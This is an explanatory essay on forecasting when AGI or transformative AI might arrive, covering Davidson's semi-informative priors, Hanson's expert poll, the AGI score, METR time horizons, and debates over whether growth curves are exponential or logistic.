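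Davidson concludes that researchers' long failure to develop AGI can't justify a very low forecast. He calculates that this failure can bring the chance of AGI by 2036 below about 5%, but not below 1%. A forecaster who gives a lower chance must have thought before the research began that AGI would take many centuries, or be using evidence from outside the model.

Davidson also considers the objection that the count should start much earlier, perhaps in 5000 BC, because people have tried to automate their work since ancient times. If every year since then counted equally, the chance of AGI by 2036 would be about 0.2%. But technology advanced far less in a year of the Bronze Age than in a year of the twentieth century. When Davidson weights each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, the seven millennia before 1956 count as only 139 to 220 modern years. With a first-trial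 probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is then about 3%.

The start date matters when the first-trial probability is high, and a forecaster may have good reason to combine a late start with a high probability. Davidson's main alternative to 1956 is 2000, when, on one estimate, a billion dollars could first buy about as much computing power as a human brain has. If earlier researchers failed because their machines were far too small, their failures are weak evidence about the chances of researchers with adequate machines.

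### Counting effort instead of years

Calendar years don't account for the growth of the field. In a second version of the model, Davidson counts each 1% increase in the total researcher-years so far as one trial. Counting every researcher-year equally would put most of the probability of AGI within a period of about twenty years, because the number of researchers has grown exponentially. Davidson uses percentages because the isolated forecaster has no grounds for such a precise prediction.

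He also derives the percentage rule from a model that economists use for research. Let A be the level of AI technology and L the number of researchers, and suppose that technology improves at the rate

dA/dt = δ L A^φ

Here δ is a constant and φ describes how past progress affects new progress. Earlier discoveries make later ones easier if φ is positive and harder if it is negative. If φ is below 1, A is proportional to R^(1/(1 − φ)), where R is the total number of researcher-years so far. A 1% increase in R therefore always improves the technology by the same percentage, which is about 2% if φ is 0.5. Davidson then assumes that each 1% improvement in the technology has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. This assumption doesn't follow from the economic model, and he acknowledges that it isn't trivial.

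He still needs a probability for each trial, so he asks how fast a typical research field grows. The number of researchers in the United States grew by an average of 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014, and he assumes that his calendar-year figures are right for a field growing at that rate. AI has grown faster. The number of peer-reviewed AI papers rose by about 11% a year over two decades, which means that one year of AI research contains as many trials as roughly two and a half years in a typical field. The 64 years up to 2020 therefore count as 159, and the 16 years up to 2036 count as 40. The chance of AGI by 2036 becomes

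40 / (299 + 159 + 40) = 8%

Faster growth adds to both past failures and future opportunities, but it still raises the forecast because the 299 in the denominator doesn't grow. That number represents the initial expectation that AGI would be hard. If papers are a good guide and the growth continues, the forecast at the end of 2026 is 5%, compared with 2.6% using calendar years.

The growth rates are uncertain too. Davidson's sources for the growth in the number of AI researchers range from 3% to 21% a year, which gives a 3% to 11% chance of AGI by 2036. If a typical field grows at 8.6% a year instead of 4.3%, his central estimate falls from 8% to 5%.

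### Counting computation

In the third version, each trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation anyone has used to develop a single AI system. To give these trials a probability, Davidson needs to convert between computation and labour. OpenAI found that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given score on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, by a factor of 44 in seven years. That is about five and a half halvings, and total AI labour roughly doubled over the same period. His central assumption is therefore that one doubling of labour is equivalent to five doublings of computation.

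At this rate, each doubling of computation counts for about 3.3 years in a typical field. Davidson counts about 59 doublings between the computation one dollar would have bought in 1956 and the computation used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. He expected about 11 more by 2036 if the largest training run then cost $100 million, or about 21 if it cost $100 billion. The 16 years from 2020 to 2036 would therefore count as between 37 and 70 years of trials. The chance of AGI by 2036 comes to about 7% with the $100 million run and 13% with the $100 billion run.

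Davidson's central figure for computation is higher still, at 15%, because he averages these results with others based on biology. One of the biological methods starts the count at 10²¹ operations, roughly what it would take to run a human brain for two weeks, on the theory that developers would need at least that much to test an AGI. GPT-3 had used only about 300 times this amount, so by this count there had hardly been any failures. The method gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving before computation reaches 10⁴¹ operations, an estimate of all the computing that animal nervous systems did during evolution. If every tenfold increase in that range is equally likely to produce AGI, each has a chance of about 4%. Davidson expected three to six such increases by 2036, for a total of 15% to 28% once he rules out the amounts that developers have already tried.

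He admits that this departs somewhat from the spirit of the report. His list of evidence the isolated forecaster can't use includes estimates of how much computation AGI requires. The 15% therefore depends partly on a theory about how people will build AGI, which the exercise was meant to avoid.

His estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036 for the three kinds of trial, as of the end of 2020, were as follows.

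| Trial | Low first-trial probability | Central | High | High, with a late start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Computation | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

### Combining the versions

In his central estimate, Davidson gives each of the three versions a 30% weight and the remaining 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. These weights represent the forecaster's beliefs in 1956. He then updates them for the absence of AGI by 2020, which shifts weight away from the versions in which AGI was likely to arrive sooner and towards the rest.

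Reweighting assumptions to account for past failure limits how far an optimistic one can raise the forecast. Suppose a forecaster starts by giving equal weight to first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000. After 64 years of failure, the most optimistic has a weight of only 7%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 5.4%. With equal weights, the chance would have been 9.5%.

If a forecaster allows that AGI may be impossible, then beyond a certain point, having expected it to be easy makes them less confident that it's coming, because the failures so far are stronger evidence that it can't be built. Suppose they initially give impossibility a 20% chance. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, the failures up to 2020 raise that to 29%, and AGI has a 6.3% chance of arriving by 2036. With a first-trial probability of 1/10, the chance of impossibility rises to 67%, and the chance of AGI by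 2036 drops to 5.9%. Davidson takes such a large shift towards impossibility as a sign that the higher first-trial probabilities are unreasonable.

His mixture of models gives about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. Changing several inputs at once, including the weights, gives 1% at the pessimistic end and 18% at the optimistic end. By 2100 the range is 5% to 35%. Epoch AI reads the central curve as giving a 10% chance by about 2044.

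### Whether research is a series of trials

AGI was surely less likely in 1957 than in 1970, because the work of 1957 was one of the things that later work had to build on. Yet Davidson's basic model makes the first year the most likely of all. He defends it in an appendix by arguing that nobody has to believe in the trials. They are a convenient way to produce a probability distribution over how long AGI will take, and what matters is whether that distribution is sensible. With one virtual success, the chance in 1956 that AGI would arrive in the nth year was approximately

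β / (β + n)²

where β is N − 1, or 299 in the central case. The curve slopes down gently for the first few centuries and then falls off in the same way as the prior behind Gott's rule.

Davidson thinks other reasonable distributions would change the forecast for 2036 by less than a factor of two, as long as they agreed with his on the probability of success in the first century. In one of several he tries, the yearly chance stays at 1/300 regardless of past failures, and the forecast is 5.2% instead of 4.2%.

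A more realistic alternative treats AGI as several problems that researchers must all solve. Suppose there are two independent problems, each with a first-trial probability of 1/100. The chance of solving both within a century is 25%, the same as in the basic model, but the chance of doing so in the first decade is below 1% rather than 3%. This shifts probability from the early years to later ones, raising the chance of AGI by 2036 to 5.4%. With a hundred problems, the chance is 6.9%.

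These checks support his claim for the cases he tried, though he says the argument isn't conclusive. He recognises an exception for any distribution that gives AGI an especially high or low chance of arriving between 2020 and 2036. He considers such a distribution unreasonable for someone as ignorant as the isolated forecaster. Forecasters who expect AGI around 2030 do consider those years especially likely, but they rely on evidence that he deliberately set aside.

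### The reviews and later reactions

Open Philanthropy published three academic reviews with the report. The economist Robin Hanson began his *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2020) by contrasting ideal mathematical papers, which state their assumptions at the start, with papers that scatter them throughout the text. This matters for the report's forecast because a reader who accepts the 8% also accepts a growth rate for American research and an exchange rate based on one image-recognition test.

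The computer scientist Joseph Halpern objected to representing this kind of uncertainty with a single set of probabilities. Someone who knows that a coin is fair and someone who knows nothing about a coin might both give heads a 50% chance, but the first person would barely react to a run of tails and the second would react strongly. The number of virtual successes captures part of this difference, but readers who see only the final percentage miss it. The philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser thought the decimal place in that percentage, which was 7.3% in the version they reviewed, gave a misleading impression of precision. Davidson agrees that only the first significant figure means anything.

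Later readers disagreed about how damaging the reviews were. One considered all three strongly negative. Another replied that the complaints were mostly about precision and method rather than whether 8% was too high or too low, and that Halpern had also called the report the most serious attempt of its kind.

People also disagree about how much the report influenced its sponsor. Karnofsky drew on it in 2021 when he argued that this could be the most important century in history. Some critics later accused funders of relying on it far too heavily. One argued that AI had by then overcome the engineering challenges of the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for human in conversation, and that funders who accepted this should discard the priors because they had failed to predict AI progress. But in the online discussion *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a commenter with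 some inside knowledge of the foundation recalled that the report implied much longer timelines than another Open Philanthropy study, which had a median of about 30 years. The commenter doubted that these beliefs made much difference to grants for technical research.

The argument from the Turing test shows a limit of the method but doesn't refute it. AI systems have become much better at conversation, but that doesn't prove that a forecaster who gave AGI an 8% chance was wrong. However, the model can't take account of that improvement, so a forecaster who stopped at 8% would be ignoring it.

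### What the prior leaves out

Davidson deliberately excludes claims such as "we are x% of the way to AGI". He thinks many people aren't in a position to judge them, and he wants to know what they should believe before they try. A forecaster who starts from 5%, say, can then ask whether the other evidence supports a higher or lower probability. The isolated forecaster also can't use surveys of AI researchers, comparisons between AI systems and the brain, or even the observation in 2021 that existing systems were too limited to become AGI by 2023.

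He acknowledges several limitations of the method. It excludes the evidence that some people consider most important. It gives too high a chance of AGI in the next few years when existing systems are clearly far from it. It also doesn't respond well to small changes in the definition of AGI, because nobody's sense of how long "ambitious technologies" take is precise enough to distinguish a slightly easier version from a slightly harder one. He suggests checking how accurate the method's probabilities would have been for technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important, but leaves this for future research.

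The simplest way for a forecaster to restore some of the missing evidence is to rule out AGI before some date. When Davidson assumed in 2021 that AGI wouldn't arrive by the end of 2025, his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 fell from 8% to 4.6%. That assumption has since come true, so 4.6% is a better starting point for a forecaster today than the usually quoted 8%.

Evidence about the remaining problems can have a much larger effect. Davidson illustrates this with independent problems that researchers had failed to solve between 1956 and 2020, each with a first-trial probability of 1/2, as under Laplace's rule. The chance of AGI by 2036 was 20% if one such problem remained in 2020, 4% if two remained, and 0.8% if three remained. The number of problems already solved doesn't affect this calculation, because the problems are independent and solving one provides no evidence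 about the others. If success on some problems does make the rest look easier, the chance should be higher, but the forecaster still needs to know what remains to be done.

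## Estimating how much of the distance has been covered

Davidson's isolated forecaster never sees an AI system, so they can't say how much of the work is done. Robin Hanson, who later reviewed Davidson's report, asked AI researchers that question. The formula for the years remaining, T × (1 − f)/f, still applies if a field keeps progressing at the same speed, but f is now an estimate of the share of the distance to human-level ability that the field covered in T years.

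### Hanson's poll

In *AI Progress Estimate*, a 2012 blog post, Hanson guessed that the use of probability in AI, his old specialty, had come 5–10% of the way to human-level ability in twenty years. He had noticed no acceleration, and the other veterans he asked at a conference roughly agreed. At that pace, the rest would take another 180 years if the field had come 10% of the way, or 380 years if it had come 5%. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away at current rates of progress, and perhaps many centuries.

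He kept asking experts until 2017. He wanted them to judge each field as researchers had conceived of it twenty years earlier, so that they wouldn't just pick out whatever had gone well. Most of the answers are below.

| Expert and year | Field | Distance covered in 20 years | Change of pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | Analogical reasoning | 5% | None |
| Murray Shanahan, 2012 | Knowledge representation | 10% | None |
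| Wendy Hall, 2013 | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | Not given |
| Claire Cardie, 2013 | Language | 20% | Not given |
| Boi Faltings, 2013 | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | Not given |
| Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster |
| Timothy Meese, 2014 | Early vision | 5% | Slower |
| Francesca Rossi, 2015 | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower |
| David Kelley, 2015 | Big data analysis | 5% | Faster in the last 2–3 years |
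| Henry Kautz, 2016 | Language | 10% | Faster in the last 5 years |
| Jeff Legault, 2016 | Robotics | 5% | Faster in the last 5 years |
| Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | Explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% | Not given |

These experts had different ideas of what human level meant. Constraint satisfaction means finding values that meet a set of conditions, as in drawing up a timetable. Faltings thought that computers had passed humans at it by about 1993, and Kautz agreed that they had reached human level by then. Rossi, whose field sounds nearly the same, thought it had come a tenth of the way to human level.

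Kelley, Kautz and Legault, who answered Hanson one after another in 2015 and 2016, all said that progress had sped up in the previous few years. A calculation that assumes constant speed was therefore already doubtful for their fields.

### Asking more researchers

Machine learning researchers answered a similar question in a larger survey in 2016. They considered where their area stood when they started working in it, where it stood at the time of the survey, and where it would need to be for roughly human-level ability at its tasks, then estimated what fraction of the whole distance it had covered. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* extrapolated from 107 of the answers and got a median of 36 years from 2020, or 2056. The same calculation with Hanson's answers gave 372 years, or 2392.

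Hanson's results had already puzzled people, because surveys that asked for a date got much earlier answers. Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view*, noted that experts expected human-level AI in thirty or forty years, even though most of the fields in Hanson's poll had moved only 5–10% of the way in twenty years. She offered several explanations. People may be too optimistic when asked directly for a date, but lean towards the outside view when asked about past progress. Hanson, who asked in conversation, may have drawn out answers close to his own. Or both questions may be so hard that the answers are meaningless.

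The 2016 survey asked the same people both questions, and both led to 2056. For the direct question, that was the median date for an even chance of human-level AI. This suggests Hanson's late dates came more from his choice of people than from his question. The match may be partly luck, though, because other ways of asking for a date gave less consistent results.

Experience made an enormous difference.

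| Time working in the field | Answers | Median years remaining, from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 years | 69 | 24 |
| At least 10 years | 38 | 86 |
| At least 20 years | 8 | 142 |

Eight people are too few to rely on, but acceleration would produce this pattern, and 67% of respondents said that their field was accelerating. Suppose that the distance covered doubles every five years and reached 20% in 2016. A researcher who started in 1996 has seen it rise from 1.25% to 20%, slightly under one point a year, and so expects the other 80 points to take 85 years. A researcher who started in 2011 has seen it rise by two points a year and expects them to take 40 years. They would actually take about 12 years, because 20% is only 2.3 doublings short of 100%. Both researchers are right about past progress, but they overestimate the time remaining by assuming a constant rate, and the veteran overestimates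 it more.

Similarly, Grace suggested that researchers might think of steady exponential growth as normal and so report "no acceleration" while expecting the field to cover the remaining distance much faster.

The growth of computing power also gives us reason to doubt the 372 years. If the computing power available for AI grew a thousandfold in the twenty years before Hanson's poll, then 372 more years at the same pace would multiply it by about 10⁵⁶. A training run that many times larger than GPT-3's would take more than 10⁷⁸ operations, whereas Davidson estimated that all animal nervous systems performed 10⁴¹ operations during evolution. It's hard to believe that AI needs so much more computation than evolution did. Someone who thinks ideas are the bottleneck can reject this argument, but then they need a reason to expect ideas to arrive at a constant rate.

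AI Impacts also assumed that human-level AI arrives when the median field reaches human level. If every field must reach that level, human-level AI arrives only when the slowest one does, and Husfeldt's answer implies that this would take almost 4,000 more years. If a single method can advance many fields at once, human-level AI may arrive earlier than even the median field's estimate suggests.

### Whether there is a single road

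These calculations all assume that AI research is moving towards human-level intelligence along a measurable path. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel doubted this from early on. *Foundations of scientific research (Foundations of Research Activities)* (2012) reprints his comments on a paper by McCarthy. Bar-Hillel saw an enormous gap between McCarthy's general programme and carrying it out in even one simple case. He wasn't persuaded that anyone had yet taken the first step towards closing it.

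Bar-Hillel later named this mistake the *first-step fallacy*, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made it famous. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) relates Dreyfus's complaint that researchers imagined a continuous path from their first programs to AI, on which even a trivial advance brought them closer. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Mitchell is also the researcher who told Hanson that her field had come 5% of the way.

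Dreyfus (2012) went further in *A History of First Step Fallacies*, arguing that early success can't show that a project will succeed, because there may be a serious obstacle ahead that nobody has noticed. He added that if AI is impossible, it makes no sense to talk of incremental progress towards it.

The mathematician and AI researcher Seymour Papert, in an early reply titled *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), mocked the idea that a computer-controlled arm couldn't be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong. Critics can be wrong about which obstacles are serious, just as enthusiasts can overlook them.

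A better reply is that the fallacy undermines only one kind of inference. A monkey in a tree gives no reason to expect a moon landing, but it doesn't show how far away the landing is either. Someone who takes Dreyfus seriously should put less weight on measured progress and use a prior for the rest. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that progress on some measure leads to AGI, and a 70% chance of AGI by 2036 if it does. If it doesn't, they use a prior of 5%, close to Davidson's updated figure. The combined forecast is 44%, which is more than a third lower than the original 70% but far higher than the prior alone.

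The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI has advanced but doubt anyone can say how far it has left to go. In a 2024 essay on their site, AI Snake Oil, they describe a "ladder of generality" on which each rung makes it easier to get a computer to do something new. An early rung was the move from special-purpose machines to programmable ones, and the latest at the time of the essay was language models trained to follow instructions. They think an unknown number of rungs remain before AI can do any economically valuable job as well as any human. They also think researchers on every rung have been terrible at predicting how far the current approach would go and when the next rung would arrive.

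A forecaster who doesn't know how many steps remain before AGI can still assign a probability to each possible number. Suppose that each step is like one of Davidson's unsolved problems, and that one, two or three remaining steps are equally likely. Averaging his figures for these cases gives about an 8% chance, as of 2020, of AGI by 2036. Four fifths of that comes from the case where only one step remains, so the forecast depends mostly on how likely the forecaster thinks it is that we are already close to AGI.

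### The AGI score

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to specify the endpoint by using humans, the one example of general intelligence we have. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the range and proficiency of a well-educated adult's mental abilities. They take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists derived from more than a century of intelligence tests. They score AI on ten domains worth ten points each, and a total of 100% means AGI.

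| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The tests are often easy for people. One item for long-term storage is recalling the name of someone met the day before, and both models scored zero in that domain.

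The language results count against Hanson's method. If progress continued from 2013 at the pace Cardie estimated, 20% of the distance in twenty years, AI would reach human-level language in 2093. Kautz's estimate of 10% gives 2196. GPT-5 had full marks for reading and writing by 2025. Those marks are measured against a well-educated adult, which may be a lower standard than Cardie or Kautz had in mind, but probably not by 68 years' worth of research.

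Extrapolating the total score is unreliable because progress has been uneven across domains. The score rose 30 points in the 29 months between OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025. At that rate, the other 43 points would take about 42 months, and AGI would arrive in early 2029. But a third of the gain came from reading and mathematics, where GPT-5 already has full marks. More than half of the missing points are in memory storage, memory retrieval and speed, where GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4, so extrapolating those domains separately gives no date.

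Mitchell's paper explains why the last points might be the hardest. She cites the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's remark that "easy things are hard". People do some things so effortlessly that they don't notice how complicated they are. Giving ten points to calculus and related mathematics and ten to remembering what happened yesterday doesn't mean that they take equal work.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI (2025)* challenges the use of an ordinary average, which lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes a root, falls sharply if any score is very low. GPT-4 had full marks in four of the five parts of general knowledge and nothing for culture, so its ordinary average is 80 but its geometric mean is 6.3. GPT-5 scored half marks for culture, which raises its ordinary average to 90 and its geometric mean to 87. The newer model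 therefore improved slightly by the ordinary average but covered most of the distance to full marks by the geometric mean.

The geometric mean also has a problem, since any zero score makes the whole mean zero. GPT-4's figure of 6.3 therefore requires replacing the zero with a tiny number, which works out to about 0.0001 on a scale of 100. Replacing it with 1 would give GPT-4 a score of 40. A strict geometric mean of all ten domains would put GPT-5 at 0% because it scores zero on memory storage. This fits the idea that a mind that can't form new memories isn't general, but it makes the measure useless for judging progress until every domain scores above zero.

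*Definitional alignment before capability alignment (2026)* praises the definition for drawing on a century of test design and for specifying which humans it compares machines with, but finds it ambiguous whether a system qualifies if it performs well only when prompted. This matters for forecasting transformative AI because a machine that waits for instructions may change the world less than one that takes on projects by itself. Hendrycks and colleagues describe their standard as human-level AI rather than "economy-level AI", and say that the score doesn't directly predict automation.

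The score also doesn't show whether the machines have the abilities its tests are named after. Dreyfus thought common sense would be the unexpected obstacle, and both GPT-4 and GPT-5 got full marks for it on questions such as what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete. Mitchell would not take those marks as proof of common sense, because she warns against "wishful mnemonics", the habit of naming a test after a human skill and assuming that a machine with a high score has the skill.

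Newer models have kept improving by other measures. On Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, GPT-4 scores 126 and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scores 162. But no score on the index is defined as AGI, so it can be used to measure the rate of progress but not the distance left to AGI.

### Time horizons

Time horizons measure progress in hours of skilled human work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by researchers at the testing organisation METR, introduced the measure and defined it as the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate.

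The researchers first time people on a set of tasks, most of them in software and research. They then run the AI system on the same tasks and fit a curve that falls from near-certain success on short ones to near-certain failure on long ones. A standard curve of this kind is

P = 1 / (1 + (L/h)^k)

where P is the chance of success, L the length of the task, h the time horizon and k how steeply the curve falls. When L equals h, the chance is 50%.

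In the 2025 paper, the leading systems had horizons of around 110 minutes, and the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, evaluated the next month, measured 16 hours or more. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

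Shorter values are uncertain too. *How to game the METR plot*, an online critique, points out that only 14 of the tasks take between one and four hours, the range that mattered for most of 2025. It adds that the topics of these tasks are public, so a company could train for them, even by accident. A commenter replied that six years of earlier data and similar trends in other datasets also support exponential growth. That evidence supports the trend more than it supports any one model's value. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that errors in the human times may have inflated the best models' horizons. It estimates that correcting them would cut the values by about 30%, with a plausible range of 0% to 60%.

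An error of that size hardly changes a forecast. A 30% cut in the horizon is about half a doubling. If horizons double every four months, that delays any later milestone by about two months, and a 60% cut delays it by about five.

The kind of task matters far more. METR (2026) found similar horizons in mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen. That gap is five to seven doublings, or about two years if each doubling takes four months. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

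The required success rate also affects the estimate. If k is 1, for example, a system with a 16-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time on four-hour tasks, but 99% of the time only on tasks of ten minutes or less. *Where's my ten minute AGI*, an essay written when the best systems had horizons of about an hour, gives reliability as one reason why AI hadn't automated many jobs that take people much less than an hour.

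### Choosing the finishing line

To get a date from time horizons, a forecaster has to pick the horizon that would count as the arrival of transformative AI. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, a year is about 2,000, and a 40-year career is about 80,000. The table starts from a horizon of 16 hours and uses two doubling times, without considering whether either will hold.

| Finishing line | Doublings needed | At four months each | At seven months each |
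|---|---|---|---|
| A work-month | 3.4 | 14 months | 24 months |
| A work-year | 7.0 | 28 months | 49 months |
| A career | 12.3 | 49 months | 86 months |

Counted from March 2026, the dates range from May 2027 to 2033. Raising the threshold from a work-month to a work-year adds 14 months at the faster pace and 25 at the slower. Slowing the pace from a doubling every four months to one every seven adds 10 months for a work-month and 21 for a work-year. The choice of threshold therefore matters at least as much as the pace, although people argue much more about the pace. A forecaster who assumes the faster pace but requires a career's worth of work gets 49 months, the same as one who assumes the slower pace and requires only a work-year.

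The horizon doesn't give an obvious percentage either. A 16-hour horizon is 0.8% of the way to a work-year if measured in hours, but 59% if measured in doublings from a one-minute task. Doublings suit a quantity that grows exponentially, but they require a starting point, and one minute is as arbitrary a choice as 1956.

Kokotajlo's threshold for an automated coder is a finish line of this kind. He and his colleagues leave open the possibility that no finite horizon is enough, in which case the table needs a row with no date.

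### Lines that AI has already crossed

Forecasters can look at what happened when AI reached past goals. Faltings says computers passed humans at constraint satisfaction more than thirty years ago. Mitchell reports that by 2021 the best systems had beaten the measured human scores on three widely used language benchmarks, including two named for question answering and reading comprehension. She argues that the tests covered narrow versions of those skills, and that systems could often exploit statistical shortcuts in the tests.

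Since then, AI models have mastered benchmarks faster. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis dropped three benchmarks from its index because the top models had largely mastered them. It replaced them with harder ones, and the leading model scored 51 on the revised index.

ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments that people can solve without training, seemed further from being solved. In the spring of 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. That September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under ARC Prize's standard conditions and 99.9% with a setup that used OpenAI's own features for managing long contexts. Anyone who had measured the distance by the spring scores would have thought that nearly all of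 it remained.

Nothing on the scale of Ord's criteria for transformative AI, such as half of all people becoming permanently unemployable, has followed. One explanation is that the benchmarks measured too little, so transformative AI is further away than it seemed. Another is that AI's effects lag behind its abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor take this second view, arguing that AGI isn't a clear threshold and that AI's impact will depend on its slow spread through society (summarised in Berkman Klein Center, 2025). In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit*, a conversation between Narayanan and the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, Cotra describes one source of delay that Narayanan had proposed. Products such as self-driving cars have to fail in real conditions before they can improve, and people may not want to be the test subjects.

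The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If the tests were too narrow, AGI itself is further off than the scores suggest, but if society is slow to adopt AI, AGI could be close and transformative AI still decades away. A lag in adoption is a poor explanation for constraint satisfaction, which has had more than thirty years to transform the world, and not much better for the reading tests. It could still be right for the systems of 2026, which are too new to tell.

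## Whether the present pace of progress will last

The dates calculated from time horizons ran from May 2027 to 2033, and all of them depend on the assumption that horizons would keep doubling at a fixed rate. That can't continue forever, so forecasters want to know when growth will slow. But the early part of a growth curve contains very little information about where it will level off.

### Why a growth curve hides its ceiling

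Many things that grow exponentially at first turn out to follow a *logistic* curve, an S-shape that flattens as it nears a ceiling. If x is the present level, K the ceiling and r the growth rate at the very start, then

dx/dt = r x (1 − x/K)

The growth rate at any moment is r(1 − x/K), so it has fallen by exactly the share of the ceiling reached so far.

| Share of the ceiling reached | Growth rate, as a share of the starting rate | Doublings left |
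|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 6.6 |
| 10% | 90% | 3.3 |
| 25% | 75% | 2 |
| 50% | 50% | 1 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.15 |

When a logistic curve reaches 10% of its ceiling, its growth rate is only 10% below that of a pure exponential, though just 3.3 doublings remain. If doublings took four months at the start, they now take about 4.4 months, and the curve will reach half its ceiling in a little over a year.

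Forecasts of AI time horizons depend heavily on where the ceiling is. If a horizon of 16 hours is 10% of the ceiling, horizons will never quite reach a work-month. If it is 0.1%, they will pass a work-year with little slowdown. Today's growth rates in these two cases differ by only about a tenth. Nobody can measure growth that precisely, since estimates of the doubling time have ranged from four to seven months depending on the years and models included.

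### Fitting curves to the same data

The METR researchers fitted an exponential curve to their time horizons, and it accounted for nearly all the variation (R² of at least 0.96). Straight lines and hyperbolas fitted poorly. But the researchers acknowledge in an appendix to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that the first part of a logistic curve looks very similar to an exponential. Without signs of levelling off, they consider it essentially impossible to predict when a plateau will come, if it comes at all. They also note that a double exponential, which grows faster than an exponential, can closely fit the same data.

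In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's time-horizon figures for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The curve's inflection point, where growth starts to slow, was 6 June 2025. They also tried treating a model's horizon as the product of its basic ability and its trained ability to reason step by step, with a separate curve for each.

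| Curve | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| One S-curve | 27 |
| Two S-curves, for basic ability and reasoning | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Two flexible curves (splines) | 512 |
| Two exponentials | 2,875 |

These errors don't show which shape is right. Ge and colleagues minimised this particular error only when fitting the single S-curve, whereas METR minimised the error in the logarithm of the horizon. Squared errors in raw minutes depend almost entirely on the latest models, because a miss of ten minutes counts the same for a two-hour horizon as for a two-second one. The two exponentials in the last row have a larger error than METR's single exponential, yet they can imitate it almost perfectly if the contribution of reasoning is set close to zero, so they could hardly have done worse with the same fitting method. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, and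 they present a plateau as a plausible alternative without claiming to have shown that one is coming.

The paper's single S-curve has since failed. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. With that point in June 2025, when the best horizons were around two hours, the ceiling would be around four. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in the month the paper appeared. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its set of tasks, but even a 60% cut, the largest correction METR considers plausible, would leave Opus 4.6 above the ceiling. The exponential with a seven-month doubling time was also too low. It would have taken a two-hour horizon to about five hours by March 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was measured at 16 hours or more.

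The version with two S-curves is harder to test because its projections stay close to METR's until about July 2026. It puts the inflection in basic ability in November 2024 and the one in reasoning in June 2026. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of evenly spaced S-curves can look roughly exponential for a long time, as each new technology takes over from the last, and then flatten after the final one. On this view, whether the present pace lasts depends on another breakthrough as large as reasoning, and they concede that they can't tell from the curve whether one will arrive.

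### Faster than exponential

Other forecasters have bet on acceleration. In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progress runs away within a few years. In one of the growth curves in its timelines model, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes D months, n doublings take

10D × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

However large n becomes, the total never exceeds 10D. With a first doubling of four months, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months.

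The online essay *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) objected that with such a curve, the forecast barely depends on how capable AI systems are now. The table shows how long it would take to reach a work-year horizon from different starting points.

| Horizon today | Every doubling takes four months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 28 months | 21 months |
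| 1 minute | 68 months | 33 months |
| A twentieth of a second | 108 months | 38 months |

A system that could barely do anything would be only 17 months behind today's best. The curve also matched the historical record poorly, according to the essay. Running it backwards from a 16-hour horizon, with the last doubling taking a little over four months, puts GPT-2's two-second horizon about twelve and a half years earlier, but the actual gap was seven years.

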